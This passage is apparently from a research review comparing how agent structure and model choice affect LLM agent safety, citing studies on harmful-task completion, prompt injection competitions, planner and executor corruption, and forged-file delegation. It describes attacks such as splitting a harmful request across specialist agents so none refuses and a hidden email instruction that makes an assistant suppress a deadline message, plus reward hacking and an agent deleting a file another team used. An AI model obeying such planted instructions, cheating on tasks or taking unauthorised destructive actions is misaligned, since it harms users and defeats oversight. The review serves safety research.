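The best evidence for clustering comes from Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They collected 2,888 reported vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and found that only 41 needed a language model to take part in the attack. In 20 of these, the program executed code or an expression that the model had written, and in seven more it ran a model-written database query. Another seven involved the model's choice or use of tools, four the display of its output,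 and three the parsing of its output.

Ma and colleagues compared 41 vulnerabilities that needed a model with 75 in the same kind of software that did not. Of the 41, 21 were critical, the highest severity rating. That was a larger share than in the comparison group, though the paper's abstract and main text disagree about the size of the gap. Because the comparison is between flaws that need a model and flaws that don't, it can't show clustering. That would require knowing how often programs execute model output at all.

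In Weng and colleagues' survey, programs ran 66 of 917 outputs (7%) as code or queries. Among the flaws Ma and colleagues studied, 27 of 41 (66%) involved running output this way, so execution is about nine times as common among the flaws as among the outputs. The comparison is rough, because Ma and colleagues included frameworks and libraries, which Weng and colleagues left out. Security researchers also have good reason to look first where code runs, because flaws there tend to get high severity ratings.

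Wang, Hou and colleagues found a different pattern when they ran AgentFlow on 5,399 projects. It flagged 238 (4.4%) because text in a prompt could influence a sensitive tool. Of these, 129 had a risky path to sending data out, 74 to reading or changing files, 42 to database queries and 41 to running commands or code, with some projects in more than one group. Sending data out was about three times as common as running commands or code, and a plain tool caller can do it by sending an email.

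The study had no comparison group and doesn't report how many of the 5,399 projects had each kind of tool, so sending may lead the list simply because more agents can do it. Two of the researchers checked 100 of AgentFlow's reports by hand and found that 73 were real vulnerabilities. Most of the false alarms involved a real path to a fairly harmless operation, such as a read-only query. They also found nine missed risks among 100 agents that AgentFlow had not flagged.

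A path to a dangerous operation isn't necessarily a flaw. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that all run a system command. In the first, the agent's input reaches the command. In the second, a fixed value replaces the input first, so the agent can't influence the command. In the third, the input reaches the command, but the program checks it against a list of permitted values. A scanner that only looks for the command would treat all three alike.

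Cui's analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 repositories, and evidence that input could reach 41% of them. It found signs of a safeguard for 13% of all operations, but for 42% of those that execute code generated at run time. It recovered no explicit information about privileges. Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests, and 20 of them were protected well enough, or used narrowly enough, not to count as vulnerabilities.

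Those figures might suggest that developers protect code execution more carefully, but Cui warns that they partly reflect what the analyser can detect. A visible safeguard may also be inadequate. In Weng and colleagues' survey, 82% of call sites had checks in code both before and after the model call, but only 5.3% met all the requirements for their job.

To get those requirements, Weng and colleagues had one AI agent describe what each call site was for. A second agent, which never saw the code, then worked out what checks the call site needed. The comparison between positions is fair because the same method covers every call site in the same programs. The programs failed to meet 61% of the requirements where the output was decision-relevant and 66% elsewhere, so missing safeguards were no more common where the model had more control.

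The consequences depended on how the program used the output. Weng and colleagues found 60 exploitable weaknesses, nine of them critical. All nine occurred where a model's output steered the program, was executed or became data that the program relied on. The last of these uses falls outside their definition of decision-relevant, so that definition would have missed one kind of place where critical weaknesses occurred. Severity ratings also reflect what an attacker could do, so part of the link between executing code and a critical rating is built into the ratings.

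Weng and colleagues then used a single model to test the 58 weaknesses that depended on a model's reply. The model produced the dangerous output for 36. In 15 of the other 22 cases, the model or its hosting service refused, and another model might have complied with no change to the program's code.

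## Experiments that keep the model and change the structure around it

Source code shows what a program lets a model do, but not what the model will do given a harmful request. Researchers can test that by running the same model in several structures and comparing the results.

Comparisons that keep the model and change the structure around it are still fairly rare. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that attacked agents and released their materials, and found that most of the evidence came from single agents. The most detailed comparison, published by Hagag and colleagues in April 2026, covers 13 arrangements of agents.

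### Thirteen arrangements

Hagag and colleagues adapted three collections of harmful requests that other researchers had written for single agents. The 100 browser tasks include phishing and fraud, the 160 coding tasks are requests for malware, and the 44 desktop tasks include harassment and disinformation. In every test, a malicious user asks directly for the harmful thing. The agents' prompts contain nothing about safety, so any refusal comes from the model's training.

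Seven of the arrangements differ in how they divide the work. One is a single agent with every tool. Three have a planner that directs one executor. The planner gives the executor a rough goal in the first, gives it a detailed list of actions in the second, and takes back control after each action in the third. In the last three, the planner directs two, three or four specialists, each with only some of the tools. With four specialists on browser tasks, one clicks, one fills in forms, one scrolls and one opens pages. All messages go through the planner, in a layout known as a star.

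Two more arrangements keep four specialists but remove the planner. In a chain, the specialists work in a fixed order and each receives the previous one's output. In a mesh, any specialist can hand work to any other. The last four arrangements are versions of the star and the mesh in which agents can also see either their own earlier reasoning or everything that every agent has thought and done.

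The system as a whole has essentially the same tools in every arrangement, and no person approves its actions, so permissions and approvals can't explain the differences. But the prompts do change with the structure. Even the single agent chooses its own actions and decides when to stop, so the study compares roles among models, not the steps of the ladder.

The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed in the nine arrangements without extra memory.

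| Arrangement | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Planner gives one executor a rough goal | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Planner gives one executor a detailed plan | 5% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Planner supervises each action | 3% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Star, two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star, three specialists | 27% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Star, four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
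| Chain, four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

On browser tasks, adding a planner and one executor seemed to lower GPT-4o's rate of completing harmful tasks from 10% to 3%, while adding two specialists raised it to 38%. With 100 tasks, the drop could be chance, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 1% to 8.5% for the 3% result, and 5.5% to 17% for the 10% result). The rise to 38% is much too large to be chance.

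Hagag and colleagues found that GPT-4o's refusal rate at the planning stage of browser tasks rose from 75% as a single agent to 94% when it gave one executor a rough goal, but fell to 40% when it directed two specialists. The specialist arrangements still completed 95% to 98% of harmless browser tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent.

On coding tasks, every arrangement with several agents was less safe than the single agent. The chain, in which specialists design, write, review and test the code in that order, was the worst. Planning refusals fell from 84% for the single agent to 8% for the chain. Hagag and colleagues suggest that because real software teams work in the same order, a request for malware looks like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later agents.

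No layout was safest on every kind of task. Among the layouts with four specialists, the star was the riskiest on browser tasks and the safest on the other two kinds. On browser tasks, the mesh did less harm than even the single agent, but it completed only 81% of the harmless ones.

The desktop results are the weakest. There were only 44 tasks, so the difference between 4.5% and 15.9% is five tasks (two versus seven). GPT-4o also completed almost none of the harmless desktop tasks, so it may have done little harm there partly because it could complete few tasks of any kind. Scoring adds some noise too, because language models judged the outcomes. A late spot check of a tenth of the remaining logs found errors in 7% of those checked, which the researchers corrected.

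### Fragments of a request

Hagag and colleagues' main explanation is fragmentation, meaning that each specialist sees too little of the request to recognise that it is harmful. In one task, the user wants to pose as a vendor in an email asking a manager for sensitive project details. A single GPT-4o agent refused, but none of the agents in the star with four specialists did. The planner told one specialist to fill in the address, subject and message, then told another to click "Send". Specialists start each call with only the planner's latest instruction in context, so the one that clicked "Send" never saw the user's request.

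This convincingly explains why the specialists comply, but not why the planner does. The planner receives the whole request in every star arrangement, and on browser tasks it was the planner that stopped refusing. Hagag and colleagues add that planners break tasks up without checking whether the tasks are safe. The planner that supervised a single executor refused 82% of requests, even though it also worked one action at a time. That counts against one possible explanation, that a planner complies because it only has to name the next click and never evaluates the harmful plan as a whole.

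Several other results fit the explanation poorly. With GPT-4o, four specialists did less harm than two on both browser and coding tasks, although they should do more if smaller fragments hide more. Letting the agents see everything should also bring refusals back, but sharing all memory left the rate of completed harmful tasks almost unchanged in the browser star, from 31% to 33%, and raised it in the coding star, from 17.5% to 23.8%. The coding mesh was the only setup where more visibility steadily reduced harm, from 20.6% to 15.0%.

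Coding agents could often recognise harm from a fragment. In the star with three specialists, they refused 39% of all requests after the planner had let them through. A function that encrypts a victim's files presumably looks suspicious on its own, unlike a click on a button.

It is also hard to tell which part of a structure changes the risk. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on multi-agent security in *SoK*, and they warn that features of an architecture often change together and that interaction between agents can lower risk as well as raise it. Moving from one supervised executor to two specialists changes the number of agents, the tools each one has and the planner's prompt. The experiment shows that these changes together made GPT-4o more dangerous on browser tasks, but not which of them was responsible.

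### How much depends on the model

Hagag and colleagues repeated the browser tests with five other models. These are the shares of harmful tasks completed:

| Arrangement | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0% | 2% | 1% | 10% | 9% | 27% |
| One executor, rough goal | 0% | 4% | 0% | 5% | 21% | 29% |
| One executor, detailed plan | 3% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 23% | 34% |
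| One executor, supervised | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 11% | 31% |
| Two specialists | 1% | 3% | 7% | 38% | 40% | 42% |
| Three specialists | 3% | 2% | 3% | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| Four specialists | 3% | 2% | 1% | 31% | 37% | 35% |

The structure made little difference to GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, whose rates stayed at or below 7% throughout, but the rates for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL varied by 35 and 31 points across structures. By comparison, when each of the six models worked as a single agent, rates varied by 27 points from model to model.

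The table tests every model in every structure, so we can also calculate η², the share of variance each factor explains. Across all 42 results, the model accounts for 73% of the variance and the structure for 12%. The remaining 14% combines interaction with chance. For GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B alone, the structure accounts for 57% and the model for 30%. The structure therefore matters more than the choice among those three models, but replacing any of them with GPT-5.4 would reduce harm more than any change of structure.

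The choice of model can have a large effect for reasons other than capability. As single agents, all six models completed between 93% and 100% of the harmless browser tasks. Llama 70B and Qwen3-VL both scored 100%, and Llama 70B did the most harm. GPT-5-mini, a small model, was about as safe as GPT-5.4. Hagag and colleagues attribute the differences to safety training, or how well the developer has taught a model to refuse. The harmless tasks were too easy to rank the models by ability, so the experiment can't rule out that capability improves safety. But benchmark scores alone would predict these results poorly.

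GPT-5.4 also looks less secure by its unsafe-action rate. As a single agent, it took a harmful action in 3% of browser tasks. When it wrote a detailed plan for one executor, that rate rose to 28%, and its planning refusals fell from 93% to 61%. The two together completed only 3% of the tasks, but a system that starts on more than a quarter of harmful requests isn't reliably safe.

Results for GPT-5.4 differed on the other two sets of tasks. On coding, it completed no harmful tasks in any of the seven role arrangements and 1.2% of them in the chain. On desktop tasks, simple delegation to one executor raised its rate of harmful task completion from 11.4% to 15.9%, a difference of only two tasks.

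### Later tests with newer models

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so its results may not describe current systems. In *ORBIT* (September 2026), Hagag, Anderson and colleagues ran the browser tasks with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. The two studies share lead authors and much of their method, so *ORBIT* is a useful repeat but not an independent one.

With Qwen3-235B, moving from a single agent to a star raised the share of harmful tasks completed from 17% to 36%, an increase of 19 points (confidence interval 7 to 31). The share of tasks with any harmful action rose from 42% to 77%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the star raised completed tasks from 0% to 5%, which could be chance, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 3%. GPT-5.4 had scored 0% as a single agent in April, which also suggests that differences of a few points could be chance.

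As single agents, the models in this study ranged from 0% for Sonnet 4.6 to 27% for Llama 70B. Hagag and colleagues call the choice of model the largest factor they measured in ORBIT. They don't claim this holds generally, because the comparison covers only the browser tasks.

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), an unrelated group, found larger effects in *Delegated Misalignment*. They gave 49 harmful requests to six models. Each model worked first alone, then in both roles of a planner-executor pair, and finally in the same pair with tools for the executor.

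| Model | Complied fully when alone | Executor carried out its instruction in full | Executor made a malicious tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 36.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% | 65.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% | 16.3% |

The models differed by only 16 points when they worked alone but by 73 points in pairs without tools. Qwen3-Max was the most careful model alone but the second most compliant in a pair. Testing the models alone would therefore have been a bad way to predict which pair was safest.

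The comparison has a serious flaw, because the planner's prompt also added pressure, such as a deadline. When Ying and colleagues removed the pressure for two of the models, GPT-5's result hardly changed, but DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 77.6% to 46.9%. So the pressure accounted for about two-thirds of DeepSeek's increase over working alone.

The figures for pairs may also overstate the harm. They count any instruction that the executor carries out in full, even if the planner has removed the harmful part. On a stricter measure, DeepSeek's planner passed on a clearly harmful instruction in 28.6% of tasks once the pressure was gone, slightly less than the 30.6% DeepSeek complied with alone. But Ying and colleagues argue that planners often remove only part of the harm, and the tests with tools support this. GPT-5's planner passed on a clearly harmful instruction in 10.2% of those tests, but its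 executor made a malicious tool call in 34.7%.

An executor can also act as a safeguard, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once the executor had tools, the planner refused only 33% of requests outright, but the executor refused 65% and made no malicious calls. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports the reverse for the older Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which refused harmful tasks when it worked alone but almost never when it operated the screen for a larger system. Some of this gap may be noise, since Sonnet's refusals vary from run to run. In a repeat test, its baseline attack success rate was 27.9% on tasks where the expected figure was 0%.

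### Giving a chatbot tools

The lower steps of the ladder need a different comparison, between a model that only answers and the same model when it can act. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) makes this comparison for models that handle images as well as text. With tools, the models failed to refuse a larger share of harmful requests. The increase averaged 5.7 percentage points and occurred for every model on all three sets of requests.

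The increase was small compared with the differences between models. Adding tools raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 13.6% to 18.1% and that of AdaReasoner, a small open model, from 66.3% to 71.2%, so Opus with tools was still far safer than AdaReasoner without them.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that models would refuse a request in chat but make the unsafe tool call anyway. In some cases, a model made the call for 66% of the requests it had refused. In four of the models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so a weakened signal is at most part of the explanation.

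Complete harnesses can have much larger effects, and they can raise or lower attack success. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models alone with the same models inside agents for scientific work. Under an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request, the success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 2% to 60% in each of two chemistry harnesses. In another harness, DrugAgent, the success rate of direct requests to GPT-6 Luna fell from 2.7% to 1.3%.

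The DrugAgent result is odd because explicit refusals fell from 46.0% to 8.7% without an increase in harm. A harness can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. With one model, DrugAgent lowered accuracy on a difficult science test by 34 points and raised the attack success rate by 70. Like other comparisons of complete harnesses, these results can't isolate the effect of position.

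### Corrupting the planner or the executor

If position matters within a system, taking over the planner should do more damage than taking over the executor. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents for banking, travel, workplace chat and office tasks. In one test, an attacker altered the standing instructions of either the planner or the executor. With GPT models, the system took the harmful action in 84% of cases when the attacker controlled the planner and 71% when the attacker controlled the executor. With Gemini, the rate was 85% for both.

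Dong and colleagues attribute the advantage of attacking the planner to the planner's influence on later steps. A corrupted planner misdirects the whole task, while a corrupted executor spoils only the parts it handles. But this explanation ought to apply to Gemini too.

The choice of models may explain the difference. For a related test on the messages between agents, Dong and colleagues list GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano as the models in the GPT system, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles of the Gemini system. If the first test used the same models, the GPT planner was GPT-5-mini, the stronger of the two GPT models. Some of the 13-point gap could come from GPT-5-mini carrying out the attacker's instructions more competently than GPT-5-nano.

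In the message test, attacks on the planner succeeded more often than attacks on the executor in both systems, but the gap was again much smaller with Gemini. Text added to the planner's initial input led to the harmful action in 82% of GPT cases, compared with 61% for text added to the executor's instructions. With Gemini, the rates were 89% and 85%.

Position probably has some effect of its own, though. When the attacker tried to leak private data by altering standing instructions, the Gemini system did show a gap between the planner (77%) and the executor (63%).

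All three models came out in mid-2025. Even without tampering, the attack success rate on these systems was between 81% and 93% when a user asked for a harmful action. The results may not carry over to newer models that usually refuse such requests.

Dong and colleagues also report that systems better at their ordinary tasks were easier to attack, which would make capability a risk factor. That trend is based on three systems from each model family, and the three GPT systems differ by only 4 points in how often they took harmful actions.

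The test also assumes that the attacker has already reached the planner. The executor may be easier to reach, because it often opens files, emails and web pages. Designs that shield the planner from untrusted text depend on the executor to handle that text, but the planner still has to rely on what the executor reports.

### When the executor is a weaker model

Companies often give the executor a cheaper model than the planner. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested the consequences in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked 180 questions about a set of files in which they had planted false information. The main model either read the files itself or delegated the reading to a second model. For one type of forgery, the number of questions on which the system adopted the false answer was:

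| System | Main model reads | Same model reads for it | Weaker model reads for it | Weaker model works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 22 of 180 |
| Codex | 0 of 180 | 1 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 58 of 180 |

Delegation on its own added almost no errors, but delegating to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Terra, brought the whole system's error rate close to that of the weaker model. Wang and Mannby found the same pattern in a simple harness they built, where the errors were 0 of 540 for the main model, 11 of 540 with an equally strong reader and 553 of 900 with a weaker one.

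The pattern holds only for forgeries that the main model can spot. Codex accepted a different type of forgery in 172 of 180 cases when its main model read the files itself, so delegation could not raise the acceptance rate much.

Part of the problem seems to be that the reports leave out warnings. In a test with several forged documents, Opus 5 always noticed that the false record didn't say where it came from when it read the files itself. When it delegated the reading to Haiku 4.5, only 96 of 180 reports mentioned this, and Opus 5 accepted the false answer in 75 of the 180 cases. This resembles fragmentation, except that here the planner sees too little. But 21 of the 96 reports that included the warning still led to a wrong answer, so the planner was also at fault. Opus 5 took about half as many steps when it delegated, and Wang and Mannby suspect that it stopped checking, though they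 haven't tested this directly.

How information arrived also mattered. In a separate comparison using identical text, models accepted a false report in 102 of 120 cases when it came from their own sub-agent, but in 18 of 39 when it came as a message from another agent of equal rank.

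## Experiments that keep the structure and change the model

When Hagag and colleagues kept the structure and changed the model in their browser tests, the models differed widely in how much harm they did.

These differences need not come from capability, because developers also differ in how they train models to refuse requests, ignore planted instructions and ask before acting. A gap between two models is evidence that capability predicts risk only if harm rises or falls with a separate measure of capability, such as a benchmark score. The relationship may also differ between accidental damage, obedience to an attacker's planted instructions, and deliberate attacks that take skill.

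### Accidents and unauthorised actions

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, gave nine models the same agent prompt and the same simulated tools. They took 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting a user's files to free up disk space without checking whether they were important, and turned each run into three tests. In the knowledge test, the model reads a short description of the situation and the action and judges whether the action is risky. In the identification test, it judges the full record of the run. In the execution test, it takes over just before the risky action, and it passes only if a language-model grader gives its next actions the top safety score.

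All nine models passed at least 98% of the knowledge tests, but they did much worse when they had to act. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Recognised the risk in the record | Acted safely | Gap (points) | Acted safely with safety instructions | Acted safely with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.1% | 25.6% | 51.5 | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 18.3% | 70.1 | 55.2% | 79.6% |
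| GPT-4 | 60.4% | 18.6% | 41.8 | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 9.1% | 72.0 | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 8.5% | 73.5 | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.4% | 15.6% | 72.8 | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 4.9% | 73.5 | 16.5% | 45.4% |

For each model, Tang and colleagues compared the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it with the model's score on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. The rank correlation was ρ = −0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. They concluded that more capable models may not close the gap on their own.

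The gap is an awkward measure of harm, though. GPT-4 has the smallest gap in the table mainly because it recognised the fewest risks. It acted safely about as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose gap is 28 points larger. The share of tests in which the agent acted safely is a better measure, and it didn't reliably improve with newer models either. GPT-4o acted safely half as often as the older GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often than Claude 3 Opus.

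The graders also scored how helpful each agent was in the execution tests. For the eight models with both scores, the rank correlation between helpfulness and acting safely is 0.88. Skill at the particular job may therefore predict safe behaviour where a general ranking of ability does not. However, eight models are too few to settle this, and part of the correlation may come from the grading, since language models scored both qualities.

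Capability also mattered more once the prompt told the agent to be careful. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were almost equally unsafe without safety instructions, but with them GPT-4o acted safely twice as often. The last column of the table adds a structural change, with the same model checking each proposed action before it goes ahead. With that check, GPT-4o-mini came within a point of GPT-4o.

The low pass rates exaggerate how often these agents would cause trouble in ordinary use, because every test came from a run that had already gone wrong. The models are also old.

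Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers current models. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating on ordinary tasks, as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

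Cheating rates among the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan recorded 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. According to Faisal, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

The range is very wide, but it's hard to say how much of it comes from capability. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most capable models, so their lead could come from capability or from how they train them. Comparing these results with general capability scores for all 20 models would help separate the two explanations, especially among models from the same company.

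Gray Swan also doesn't state in its overview whether every model ran in the same harness, and a harness can have an effect this large. DrugAgent, for example, raised one model's attack success rate by 70 points.

### Resistance to manipulation

The largest tests of resistance to manipulation are public red-teaming competitions, in which people win money for making a system break its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

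Zou and colleagues compared models' robustness to attacks with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but the exceptions were so large that Zou and colleagues found little consistent correlation. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar scores but differed substantially in robustness. Zou and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as ten times the size of GPT-4o and better on benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Extra reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and barely helped o3-mini.

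The choice of model also mattered less against a persistent attacker. Zou and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks against 19 models. A single attempt got the model to break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models broke the rules in nearly all scenarios.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation from a successor competition, which tested 13 models against instructions planted in emails, web pages and code. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user.

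Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher GPQA scores tended to be slightly harder to attack (r = −0.31), but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). Even taken at face value, it would mean that GPQA scores account for only about 10% of the variation in attack success between models.

With so few models, though, this is weak evidence that capability doesn't matter. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with a strong protective effect, no effect or a slightly harmful one.

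Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more than its raw ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi. Capability may be a better guide for choosing among one developer's models than for choosing between developers. Among the three Claude models, attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5 (0.5%), followed by Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and the smaller Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

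The competition also allows a rough comparison between kinds of agent. Attackers succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that called tools, 3.1% against those that operated a screen and 2.5% against coding agents. These rates differ by a factor of about two, while the rates for different models differ by a factor of 17. The order also conflicts with the five-step ladder, which would put agents that can run commands above ordinary tool callers. But each kind of agent had its own scenarios, and Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios looked more like the models' safety training.

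Gray Swan has kept running such competitions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of this one up to August 2026. In a separate Gray Swan challenge in November 2026, attackers' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In the GPT-5.6 generation, Terra was less capable than Sol. If OpenAI still uses the names the same way, the hardest model to break was not the company's most capable one.

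### The worst harm a system can complete

Capability matters much more when the harm takes skill. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reported tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The institute built the network with strong security controls and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed. A technical fault unrelated to the test stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

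The institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. The test was also easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Switching off the safeguards helps the test isolate capability, because a trained refusal is then unlikely to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. The models also needed a position that let them act, which a router with two harmless branches would not have given them.

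A pass-or-fail test can make an improvement look more sudden than it was. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives graded results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a set of hacking challenges:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On another set of tests, which required a complete attack, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% success, but GPT-5.6 Sol still averaged 27%.

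Long tasks magnify such differences because errors accumulate across steps, as they do in a loop. If an attack needs 20 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete about 1% of attacks, while one that is right 99% of the time would complete about 82%. Real agents can retry failed steps, so the effect is probably smaller, but it helps explain how a moderate gain in skill can turn consistent failure into reliable success.

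### Does capability magnify a model's existing safety?

One proposal for reconciling these results is that capability magnifies a model's underlying safety profile, making a safe model safer and an unsafe one more dangerous (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, gave eight models 53 simulated tools and tested them on 375 harmful tasks, some disguised as legitimate work. The model chose its own tools in one version of the test, while in another the researchers supplied the right tool for each step and the model only filled in the details.

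The last column gives the average share of a task's harmful steps that the model carried out:

| Model | Refused when choosing tools | Refused when given each tool | Harmful steps carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 91.5% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.0% | 95.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4% | 93.9% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9% | 73.1% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.5% | 63.2% | 30.0% |
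| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 78.1% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0% | 40.0% | 78.9% |

The claim rests mainly on the two large Qwen models, which Ma, Zhu and colleagues rate as the most capable of the eight. Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused most harmful tasks, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking accepted most of them and carried out nearly three times as many harmful steps. The researchers consider a capable model with fragile safety the most dangerous kind, because it can reliably execute a harmful plan.

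Their own data only partly support this claim. If capability magnified poor safety, the much smaller Qwen3-32B should have done less damage than Qwen3-235B-Thinking once it accepted a task. But dividing the harmful steps carried out by the share of tasks not refused gives about 94% for the small model and 95% for the large one. The two Gemini models fit the claim better, with 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 81% for the lighter Flash.

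Across all eight models, the refusal rate has a correlation of −0.99 with harm. This is partly automatic, since a model that refuses at the start carries out no harmful steps, but the correlation leaves little of the variation in harm for capability to explain.

The test's design may explain this result. The sandbox returns prepared results, so even a small model can complete a harmful step by making the right tool call, without the skill a real attack would need. In the AI Security Institute's network, the model had to make each step work, and capability decided the outcome. The magnifier claim could therefore hold for harms that need expertise but fail for those that need only a model that complies.

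A lack of skill can also look like caution. Ma, Zhu and colleagues found that some models seemed safer on longer tasks, which they attribute to planning failures that were counted as refusals. A more capable model might lose this accidental protection.

The test also gives some evidence about position, because its two versions differ in who chooses the tools. The average refusal rate rose from 53% to 76% when the researchers supplied each tool, and it rose for every model. The model accounts for 69% of the variance in refusals, who chose the tools accounts for 24%, and the interaction between the two accounts for 7% (η², calculated from the table).

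Ma, Zhu and colleagues believe that the effort of planning suppresses a model's safety training. But supplying the tools may also have made the purpose of a disguised task more obvious, and it narrowed what the model could do at each step. Some models also became more likely to refuse tasks in general, including harmless ones. GPT-5-mini's refusals of harmless tasks rose from 10% to 35%.

### Capability and safety training

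The two large Qwen models are also the best evidence here that training can matter more than capability. They are the same size and from the same family, but their refusal rates differ by 47 points. Ma, Zhu and colleagues suspect that training one of them for complex planning weakened its earlier safety training. The Thinking model also reasons at length before it acts, which might contribute to the gap. But in Dziemian and colleagues' tests, replayed attacks worked less often on Kimi K2 with thinking on (30%) than with it off (35%), so longer reasoning isn't always harmful.

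Comparisons between model generations are harder to interpret because developers change several things at once. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, and credits changes throughout training, from the choice of data to the grading of the model's behaviour. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. New training methods for robustness contributed to the increase, so greater capability can't account for all of it.

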